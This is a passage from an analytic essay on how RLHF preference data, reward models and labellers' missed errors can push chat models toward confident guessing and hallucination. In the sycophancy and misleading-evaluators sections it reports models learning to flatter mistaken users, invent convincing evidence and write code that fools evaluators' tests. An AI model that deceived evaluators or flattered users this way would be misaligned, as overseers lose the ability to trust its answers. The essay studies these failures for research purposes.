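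When labellers agree completely (q = 1), the formula gives no finite best gap, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. In practice, regularization stops the gap from growing, for example through a penalty on large scores or by ending training early. If developers add 0.005 times the square of the gap to the loss, the gap settles at about 3.4. If they add a tenth as much, it settles at about 5.2. So when every labeller recognises an error, the size of the penalty for the wrong answer depends on a training setting.

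Real datasets make this worse. As Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, they typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, and a single choice is not enough to estimate a frequency. A reward model gets round this by treating similar pairs alike. If it is trained on thousands of comparisons between a vague answer and a specific one, it can learn roughly how often the specific one wins. The reward gap for a particular error then depends on which other pairs the model treats as similar.

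### How labellers' choices can set a threshold of 16%

Suppose that labellers prefer a right answer to an abstention 90% of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer 60% of the time. They might split 60 to 40 because some of them miss the error, or because some find "I don't know" unhelpful. The fitted gaps are

a = ln 9 = 2.20 and b = ln 1.5 = 0.41

and the answer threshold is 0.41 / (2.20 + 0.41), or about 0.16. A model that is 20% sure of a date can expect to gain 0.2 × 2.20 − 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.11, by stating it. Reinforcement learning on these scores will therefore strengthen guesses that are wrong four times out of five, even though most labellers ranked all three kinds of answer in the sensible order.

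The table below keeps the first preference at 90% and varies the second.

| Labellers who prefer an abstention to a wrong answer | Gap b | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | below 0 (always answer) |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.68 |

High thresholds are almost impossible to reach this way. For a threshold of 0.75, b must be three times a, so the odds that a labeller prefers an abstention to a wrong answer must be 9³, or 729 to 1. For a threshold of 0.9, they must be 9⁹, or about 387 million to 1, and no group of people is that consistent. The threshold would also rise if labellers cared less about right answers, though that would be an odd way to make a model cautious. If only 60% of them preferred a right answer to an abstention, while 90% preferred an abstention to a wrong answer, the threshold would be 0.84.

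Adding direct comparisons between right and wrong answers helps only a little. Suppose the dataset also contains an equal number of these comparisons, and labellers choose the right answer 99% of the time. The three frequencies are then inconsistent, because the first two imply odds of 13.5 to 1 and the third implies 99 to 1. The best compromise raises the threshold only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the extra comparisons widen the gap between right and wrong answers but do not determine where abstention belongs within it.

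These figures assume that the reward model fits the frequencies exactly. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024) describes training ten reward models independently on the same preference data and using each to score the same answer to a question about Superman. The scores differed a fair amount, and the paper reports that this happens often on a large test set. Part of the spread may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes nothing. But if retraining moved b by as much as 0.3 in either direction in the example above, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.24.

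### Agreement and cost

Even a Bradley-Terry model that fits labellers' choices perfectly would measure how obvious an improvement is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the examples of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly every labeller would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the gap in scores would be about the same.

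This is a problem for guessing in particular, because guessing improves some replies and spoils others. If a model is 30% sure of its answer to each of ten questions, answering them all instead of abstaining will make about three replies better and about seven worse. Whether it should guess depends on how much better a right answer is than abstaining, and how much worse a wrong one is.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only which response won each comparison can always correctly decide when to trade worse answers on some prompts for better answers on others. In their three-prompt example, one model removes a critical medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while its rival gives slightly better answers to the other two, each improvement worth 0.2. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements total only 0.4 units. Training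 makes such trades anyway. They found that in a DPO run where the overall loss fell, the loss on 27% of the validation prompts ended up higher than it started.

The theorem assumes that the data record only the winner of each comparison. Repeating the comparisons would also show how often each answer wins, and if the Bradley-Terry model accurately described people, those frequencies would reveal the size of each preference. The spelling example is a good reason to doubt that it does.

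*Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, traces the justification for using a single score to a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If someone's preferences satisfy a few axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and rational choice means maximising its expected value. According to the lecture, essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. For example, people's preferences drift while they are labelling and depend on how a question is framed.

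In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, utilities get their scale from choices between gambles, such as a certain £50 against a 75% chance of £100. Answering without knowing is a gamble, but labellers in RLHF see an answer that is already right or wrong. Their choice therefore doesn't show how much risk of a wrong answer they would accept for a chance at the right one.

### How reward models score confidence and doubt

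In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained reward models favour confidence regardless of quality. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test set that marks one answer in each pair as better, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence between 0 and 10. When they gave a reward model two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 or more and the other with 3 or less, it consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When they put the high figure on the worse answer and the low figure on the better one, the reward models chose the worse answer substantially more often than before.

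Leng and colleagues think this bias may explain why chat models state higher confidence after preference training. The test is somewhat artificial, though, because preference datasets rarely include answers with a numerical confidence attached, and the reward models were therefore scoring an unfamiliar kind of text.

With ordinary wording, reward models seem to penalise doubt more than they reward emphatic certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier tests in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatically certain ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. The zero point is arbitrary, so the order of the scores matters more than the negative sign.

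*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking at the time. The researchers used maths, reasoning and general knowledge questions with known answers, and wrote each answer both plainly ("The answer is...") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). A sensible reward model would rank the plain right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer. But when the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

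The models did worse still on wrong answers. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher for only 0.7% of wrong answers to the maths questions and 2.4% of those on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version higher for 63% of the wrong answers in one set of general knowledge questions. The oldest of the five models, based on DeBERTa, penalised hedges less than the others on most question sets, but it was no better than chance at telling right from wrong answers to maths problems.

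If a reward model scores the plain version of an answer above the hedged version both when the answer is right and when it is wrong, the plain version has the higher expected score whatever the probability that the answer is right. Reinforcement learning would then discourage the hedge even when the language model's confidence in the answer was only 5%.

A hedged answer still gives a particular date or name, so these results don't show where reward models would rank "I don't know". Calculating the answer threshold requires that measurement, and few published examples appear to exist. If reward models penalise an abstention as they penalise a hedge, b could be negative, as in the top row of the table above. The penalty on doubt probably starts with human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which shares some authors with the tests on hedges, traces it to a bias in their judgments.

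### Whether a higher score for the truth is enough

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chat model can settle on falsehoods even when the truth scores higher. The argument so far has assumed that training finds whatever scores highest. In the paper's mathematical model, the chat model chooses between a truthful answer and a fluent false one. The reward model approves the truthful answer with probability p(T) and the false one with probability p(F). The chat model learns only one number, θ, which it uses as the chance of approval for the false answer, with 1 − θ as the chance for the truthful one. It therefore cannot represent a case in which both answers usually win approval.

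Suppose true answers win approval with probability p(T) = 0.8 and false answers with probability p(F) = 0.6. A model that starts by giving only false answers wins approval 60% of the time, so it sets θ at 0.6. That value implies that true answers would win approval only 40% of the time, so the model keeps giving false ones. It would switch only if more than a quarter of its answers were already truthful. Xu and colleagues prove that truth is the only stable outcome if p(T) is above one half and p(F) is below it, whereas a learner that could estimate the two probabilities separately would need only p(T) > p(F).

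The result depends on using a single number to describe both answers, and there is little reason to think that RLHF does this. PPO does not derive the score of a truthful answer from the score of a false one, so a model that sometimes gives the truthful answer can learn that it scores better. The problem also disappears if the feedback comes from comparing the two answers with each other, because one wins exactly when the other loses. Their probabilities of winning then add up to 1, and a single number describes both correctly. Xu and colleagues also assume that the chat model can always choose the truthful answer, which leaves out the case of a model that lacks the answer and has to either guess or decline to answer.

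### Repairs within preference training

One family of repairs collects more information from labellers. They can say how much better the preferred answer is, and developers can convert this into a margin m in the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The chosen answer now has to win by more than m before the loss becomes small. In the earlier example, suppose that every comparison between an abstention and a wrong answer has a margin of 3, and that the other comparisons have none. This includes the 40% of abstention comparisons in which labellers chose the wrong answer. The gap b then grows from 0.41 to 2.32, and the answer threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.51. So a margin can correct the threshold, but only if its size reflects how much harm an error does. Whitfill and Slocum note that two earlier methods for using preference strength estimate that strength with a reward model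 fitted to plain comparisons. Such a method treats the labellers' rate of agreement as a measure of importance.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Money has the advantage that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1. They then fitted the scores by minimising

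loss = (r(B) − r(A) − w)²

where w is the amount a labeller would pay to go from answer A to answer B. This loss has a finite minimum even if all the labellers agree. If they would pay 1 unit to turn an abstention into a right answer and 3 units to turn a wrong answer into an abstention, the threshold is 0.75, without any need for odds of 729 to 1.

Whitfill and Slocum collected such judgments from five labellers on more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The labellers reported that each judgment took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The researchers then trained one model on the amounts and another on ordinary comparisons. The first model's squared error in predicting the amounts for new pairs was 56% smaller, though some of that advantage arose because only the first model had learned the scale used in the test. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on benchmarks of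 general answer quality such as Arena-Hard, but those benchmarks do not measure hallucination separately.

One of their sample comparisons illustrates that no scale for the strength of a preference can penalise an error that labellers don't notice. Labellers put a value of just 0.13 on replacing one explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one, against 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer. The more formal explanation adds the doubtful claim that the term comes from the structure of the atom.

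Leng and colleagues tried to correct the bias toward high confidence without collecting new human judgments. In their first method, they added high and low confidence scores to the answers in existing comparisons, then fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on the answer labellers chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. This method uses the labellers' choice as a proxy for correctness, so the reward model also learns from their mistakes.

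Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning. The formula simplifies to

reward = Δ + 2s(r − Δ)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that states zero confidence receives Δ whatever it answered, much as if it had abstained. A model that states full confidence receives more or less than Δ by twice the difference between r and Δ. The reward for expressing complete doubt is therefore the average score of recent answers, which again is unrelated to how much harm an error does. Because the reward changes linearly with s, the best strategy is always to state either full confidence or none, even when the model is 60% sure.

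Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy in tests on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, without changing accuracy much. On school maths problems where Llama could write out its reasoning, the first method reduced its average calibration error by 6.4 points compared with training on an uncorrected reward model, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Neither method helped much when Llama had to answer immediately, which is when it most needed to express doubt. It got about 11% of the problems right, and its calibration error was 88 points after ordinary training and at least 80 with either method.

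Fein and colleagues remove the penalty on hedges from a trained reward model. They average the model's internal activations over hedged answers and subtract the average for plain answers. The difference gives a direction that corresponds to hedging, and they delete the part of each activation that lies along it before the model computes a score. The table shows how often the hedged version of a wrong answer outscored the plain version, before and after the correction. Higher figures are better.

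| Reward model | Maths questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% → 60.2% | 2.4% → 47.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% → 65.8% | 6.1% → 69.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% → 52.1% | 2.9% → 82.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% → 57.2% | 28.3% → 80.4% |
| DeBERTa | 26.7% → 46.0% | 37.6% → 48.9% |

The corrected models still tended to score plain answers higher when they could distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, and tended to score hedged answers higher when they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. These are the most encouraging results among the repairs, but Fein and colleagues did not train a chat model with the corrected scores, so the effect on hallucination is unknown. The strength of the correction also needs tuning for each model. In a related test on stated confidence, full removal roughly doubled the correlation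 between confidence and correctness for Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13.

Correcting one bias can create another. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, now tend to undervalue length. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the right answer to a maths problem over a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% when it was wordy. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that such corrections redirect training pressure instead of removing it. It also notes that models may write more when they are unsure, because they hedge, so penalising length could easily penalise expressions of doubt as well.

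Other proposals address noise in the scores. Gopalan suggests estimating how uncertain the reward model is about an answer, for example by training several copies, and limiting how far the chat model can move towards answers with uncertain scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) aims for reward models that give confidence bounds as well as scores, and whose predicted preference probabilities match the true ones. Such methods could stop a chat model from exploiting chance errors in how the reward model was fitted. But a reward model that correctly predicted that 60% of labellers prefer an abstention to a wrong answer would still set the threshold at 0.16 in the earlier example.

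### What the comparisons would need to contain

Comparisons can still produce a usable penalty. The gaps depend on the preference frequencies, so suitable frequencies can produce any threshold. For example, gaps of 1 and 3 give a threshold of 0.75. To produce those gaps, labellers would have to prefer a right answer to an abstention 73% of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer 95% of the time.

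Estimating the threshold wouldn't take a huge amount of data either. If those frequencies held across questions, 100 comparisons of each kind would give a standard error of about 0.05, and 1,000 of each would reduce it to less than 0.02. A preference dataset the size of InstructGPT's could easily include that many.

To teach a model the right penalty, the dataset needs to compare right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for the same questions, because a reward model that has rarely seen abstentions compared with answers has to extrapolate their scores. Labellers need to know which answers are right. Several of them should judge each pair, so that developers can measure directly how often each answer is preferred. If questions about drug doses are to have a higher threshold than pub quiz questions, each type needs its own comparisons.

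Better labelling also brings back the problem of unanimity. Well-informed labellers with clear instructions would nearly always prefer a right answer to an abstention, and an abstention to a wrong answer. If the dataset had equal numbers of these two comparisons, regularization would make the two gaps about equal and put the threshold near 0.5. If comparisons between right answers and abstentions were ten times as common as those between abstentions and wrong answers, the gaps could be the 5.2 and 3.4 from the earlier example, which give a threshold of 0.39. If the proportions were reversed, the threshold would be 0.61. A threshold near 0.5 is much better than 0.16, but its exact value would depend on the proportions of the two comparisons in the dataset.

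Developers could avoid this by asking labellers about gambles. For example, they might ask whether a labeller would rather use an assistant that answers every question of a certain type and is right 75% of the time, or one that always declines. The success rate at which labellers split evenly is the answer threshold they want. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result does not cover such questions, because it concerns comparisons between single responses. Once developers have a threshold, they can choose margins to match it, or they can drop the comparisons for factual questions and set the rewards directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) sets them directly, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value for abstaining. A threshold of 75% would require an abstention reward of 0.5.

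## What labellers miss, and what they reward

Training can penalise wrong answers only if somebody knows which answers are wrong. Schulman's third explanation is that labellers often don't know. They have a few minutes to judge a fluent answer on an unfamiliar subject and may have no way to check it, so they go by how it sounds. If they miss most false claims, a false answer earns nearly the same reward as a true one, and a model that abstains scores worse than one that makes something up.

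The damage from label errors depends on their type. If a labeller clicks the wrong button, the error is random and unrelated to what the answers say. Accepting a false date because it is precise is a systematic error, which favours the same kind of answer every time.

### Random errors

In the earlier example, labellers preferred a right answer to an abstention 90% of the time and an abstention to a wrong answer 60% of the time, which put the answer threshold at about 0.16. Suppose that 20% of the labels are now flipped at random. The right answer keeps 80% of its wins and gains 20% of its losses:

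0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

By the same arithmetic, the 60% becomes 56%. The gap a between a right answer and an abstention shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, and the gap b between an abstention and a wrong answer shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24. The threshold rises slightly, to 0.19. Random flips move both rates the same fraction of the way towards 50%, which shrinks the larger gap by a larger fraction. Even if almost half the labels were flipped, the threshold in this example would not exceed 0.20.

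The smaller gaps do more harm than the shift in the threshold because they weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For example, if the model's guesses on some questions are right 5% of the time, it should abstain on them with or without the noise. If it starts by abstaining on 1 in 100 of these questions, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.05, then by the formula given earlier it would still answer 29% of them after training on the clean labels and 74% after training on the noisy ones. Developers can reverse this by scaling up the rewards or lowering β, but that also magnifies any errors in fitting the reward model.

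A flip rate of 20% is plausible. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. If independent random flips caused all the disagreement, each labeller would have flipped about 16% of the labels in the first group and 13% in the second. The true rates are probably lower, since some disagreement is a matter of taste.

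People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts and responses that the same person had scored. In PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of such pairs. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the typical annotator did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be justified, because similar responses can still differ in quality.

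Collecting several labels for each comparison reduces random errors. If each of three labellers errs independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study of preference training, reports a smaller gain. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, whereas independent errors would have raised it to 81%. The labellers may have shared some errors, or some comparisons may have been too close to call, since the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest ones. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

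These agreement rates cannot reveal an error that every labeller makes. If two labellers both miss a false date, they will probably both prefer the answer that contains it, and their choices will count as agreement.

### Systematic errors

Suppose that a labeller catches a false claim with probability c. If she misses it, she prefers the false answer to an abstention 90% of the time, the same rate as for a right answer, because to her they look alike. If she catches it, she prefers the false answer only 5% of the time. Overall, then,

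P(false answer preferred to abstention) = 0.9(1 − c) + 0.05c = 0.9 − 0.85c

This is above one half whenever c is below 0.4/0.85, or about 0.47. The gap b is then negative, so the model does better by answering, no matter how unlikely it is to be right. In the table, the preference for a right answer over an abstention stays at 90%.

| False claims caught | Abstention preferred to false answer | Gap b | Answer threshold |
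|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 | none (truth makes no difference) |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 | below 0 (always answer) |
| 40% | 44% | −0.24 | below 0 (always answer) |
| 60% | 61% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 78% | 1.27 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | 0.57 |

The labeller in this example would almost never choose an answer she recognised as false. Her only failing is that she misses some falsehoods. In the rows for 20% and 40%, right answers still score higher than wrong ones, so training favours accuracy where the model has learned the answer and guessing where it hasn't.

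Collecting more labels doesn't help when labellers miss false claims, because the reward model learns their errors more precisely. Majority voting can make matters worse. If three labellers each independently catch 30% of false claims, a majority vote catches only about 22%, and with five labellers it catches about 16%.

Instructions also affect what labellers reward. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for training, and truthfulness first only in the final evaluations. A labeller following the training instructions might reasonably choose a detailed answer with a known mistake over an unhelpful "I don't know". If caught falsehoods beat "I don't know" 30% of the time instead of 5%, labellers would have to catch two thirds of false claims, not 47%, before abstaining could ever beat answering. This problem is at least easy to fix, since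 developers write the instructions.

### How many errors people miss

The strongest case for this explanation needs evidence that labellers miss roughly half of false claims or more. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this directly by planting one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one answer from each pair of long factual answers, while trying to leave the style unchanged. Three people compared every pair. They declared a tie 18% of the time, and when they chose an answer, they picked the more accurate one about 77% of the time.

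On these figures, people picked the sounder answer in about 63% of all cases and the flawed one in 19%. Someone who misses the planted error but chooses anyway should be right about as often as wrong, so roughly 19 of those 63 points were probably luck. That leaves about 44% of cases in which people caught the error, just under the 47% at which abstaining becomes the better choice in the example. The estimate is rough, and people were comparing two full answers, not an answer and an abstention, but it suggests that the example's assumptions are realistic for long factual text.

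Giving labellers more time may not be enough for them to catch a model's errors. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a 2022 experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Labellers usually have less time than that. Casper and colleagues also note that developers often pay labellers per example, which encourages them to cut corners, and that some knowledge workers now pass their work to chatbots.

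Labellers also see errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors in computer-generated text and judged only 45.3% of the marks to be correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. False alarms make the model a little more cautious, but only because they lower the reward for right answers, which raises the threshold. If labellers who catch 60% of false claims also wrongly reject 10% of true ones, the threshold in the example rises from 0.17 to 0.23.

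### Confident wording

Missed errors matter more if labellers miss them more often in some styles of answer than in others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors. They instructed several language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who judged the results. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, and another marked specific errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

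Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive text. They also marked factual errors more often in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious outputs. So the cautious style made the text look less accurate to crowdworkers when it was probably more accurate. The researchers concede that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were looking for.

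An earlier part of the same study examined how much each kind of fault lowers an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it far less. But the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and a refusal to summarise an article supplied in the prompt deserves a low score. Hosking and colleagues did not test whether people are equally harsh on "I don't know" in reply to an obscure factual question, so the result does not show that raters generally punish abstention more than falsehood.

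Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68 in their data. That could mean that raters reward assertiveness, or that better answers seem more assertive. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) favours the first reading, citing a long line of psychological research in which people treat tone, fluency and length as signs of expertise.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, makes the most sweeping claim about raters' taste for confidence. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, meaning speech produced without regard to whether it is true. It argues that RLHF rewards the impression an answer makes on raters, so truth has no influence on the reward and the trained model is indifferent to truth by design.

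The argument assumes that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate but hedged one. DeVilling attributes this finding to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. But that study collected comparisons between summaries and checked label quality by measuring how often labellers agreed with researchers and with each other, which can't establish a preference for confident errors over accurate hedges. The experiment with assertive wording provides better support, but only for the weaker claim that confidence makes errors harder to see. Every study described here found that labellers catch some errors, so none shows the total indifference to truth represented by the top row of the table above, where labellers catch nothing.

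### Agreeable falsehoods

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Answers were more likely to be chosen if they matched the user's beliefs, but also if they were truthful. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

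"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether people prefer truth or agreement when the two conflict. For each of 266 common misconceptions, a model wrote two answers: a persuasive one that agreed with the misconception, selected as the best of 4,096 attempts, and a helpful one that explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

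These crowdworkers were not the users who supposedly held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no reason to feel flattered. When they chose the falsehood, it was more likely because it convinced them. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions' difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to each being true. People therefore had more trouble with misconceptions that a language model also tended to rate as true, which matters for any plan to have models check labellers' work.

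The reward model used to train Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. On the hardest misconceptions, it rated the agreeable falsehood above the helpful correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it rated the falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. An "I don't know" gives the user even less than such a correction, so it may well be rated above a convincing falsehood no more often.

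Newer work finds a smaller role for flattery in the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The effect was often largest where it was right to agree with the user. Preference data may therefore encourage false agreement on some topics and under some labelling rules, without teaching flattery in general.

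### Whether models learn what labellers miss

So far the catch rate has been fixed, but labellers find some falsehoods much harder to spot than others, and reinforcement learning can favour the ones they miss. If labellers catch 90% of one kind of false claim and 10% of another, then in the example the first kind scores 1.86 below an abstention and the second scores 1.48 above it. If the reward model can distinguish the two kinds, reinforcement learning will train the chat model to avoid the first and produce the second.

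Casper and colleagues describe a physical version of this problem. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked the same to them as moving towards it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They used RLHF to train small models either to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write a program. People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

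RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but substantially increased how often people judged their answers correct. The table shows the change in that approval rate, along with the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The first reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the second on general chat preferences. For programming, the models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

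| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If accepting a wrong answer counts as missing it, evaluators caught between 53% and 59% of wrong answers on the reading task before training, and between 30% and 35% after. In the example, that drop would take labellers from above the 47% mark to below it. The evaluators were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder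 to read but still passed the evaluators' tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The code also cut the passages so short that the chat model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training on general chat preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

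They did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. When they again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the chat model, while keeping the newer model and the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result is fragile, and its size is probably a poor guide to RLHF at a company that gives its models the text they are asked about.

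According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack information too. The reply is a weak defence of the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, but it makes the experiment relevant to Schulman's explanation, which is about labellers who cannot check what they are judging. Training on rewards from judges without the passage produced arguments that also fooled people who had it, at least under time pressure. The corrected experiment also supports the explanation, since a judge with the relevant text had much less need to go by how an answer sounded.

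### Losses that allow for noisy labels

If developers know that labellers flip a share ε of the labels at random, they can build this into the loss. With d for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, the ordinary loss, −log σ(d), becomes

loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(d) + ε σ(−d)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, given that it may have been flipped. With ε at 0.2, a single comparison can add at most −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss, so a few absurd labels can't distort the scores much. Given enough data, the fit also recovers the original preferences. In the example, it turns the observed 74% and 56% back into 90% and 60%.

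The correction then lowers the answer threshold from 0.19 back to 0.16, as intended, which makes the model slightly more willing to guess. The low threshold came from the 60% preference, which was there before the noise.

The same correction does harm when labelling errors are systematic. If labellers catch 30% of false claims, they prefer a false answer to an abstention 64.5% of the time. The loss treats this as a stronger preference weakened by noise and raises it to about 74%, which moves b from −0.60 to −1.05. Methods that discount surprising labels have a similar flaw. If only three labellers in ten notice that a date is wrong, their labels are the surprising ones, so these methods discount the correct labels.

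In principle, developers could correct for missed errors as well, by having experts check a sample of answers to estimate the catch rate. The estimate would have to be very accurate. If the true catch rate is 30%, a correction using that figure recovers the informed labeller's 5% preference for a caught falsehood. An estimate of 32% would give 10%, and 28% would give an impossible negative number. The correction would also have to apply only to false answers, so the reward model would first need to recognise them.

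### Better-informed labellers

The more direct remedy is to help labellers catch errors. In the table of catch rates, abstaining becomes worthwhile for some questions above 47%, but a threshold of 0.5 requires a catch rate of 94%. DeVilling proposes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected group of trained annotators with incentives to do well. Training can correct a labeller's taste for confident prose, but to check when an obscure chemist was born, she needs a source to consult. Selecting labellers who agree with the researchers is no substitute. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help.

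Schulman expected AI models to do part of the labellers' job. According to The Decoder, he told his Berkeley audience that "it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models", and that there were not yet good practical ways for AI to help. Since then, researchers have tried using models to criticise answers, debate them, or write test cases for them. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most such methods had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

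Adding an AI checker could help a lot if it and the labeller miss different errors. If the labeller catches 30% of false claims and the checker finds half of the rest, together they catch 65%, and the threshold in the example rises from below zero to 0.22. If the checker finds only errors the labeller would have caught, nothing changes. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) offers some evidence that their mistakes differ. It compared how people and language models judged arguments that contained logical fallacies, and found different patterns of error. But spotting a false birthday, unlike a fallacy, takes more than the text itself, and a checker trained on the same web pages as the chat model may well lack the same facts.

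Current checkers are far from reliable on realistic mistakes. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections printed in newspapers and created test articles with similar errors. GPT-5.4, a strong model, had an F1 score of 52% at picking out the wrong words. F1 combines the share of real errors that a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are justified. Short, familiar questions are easier. In the study with planted errors, AI judges did about as well as the test could measure, even without outside tools, on pairs of short answers from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions about common misconceptions.

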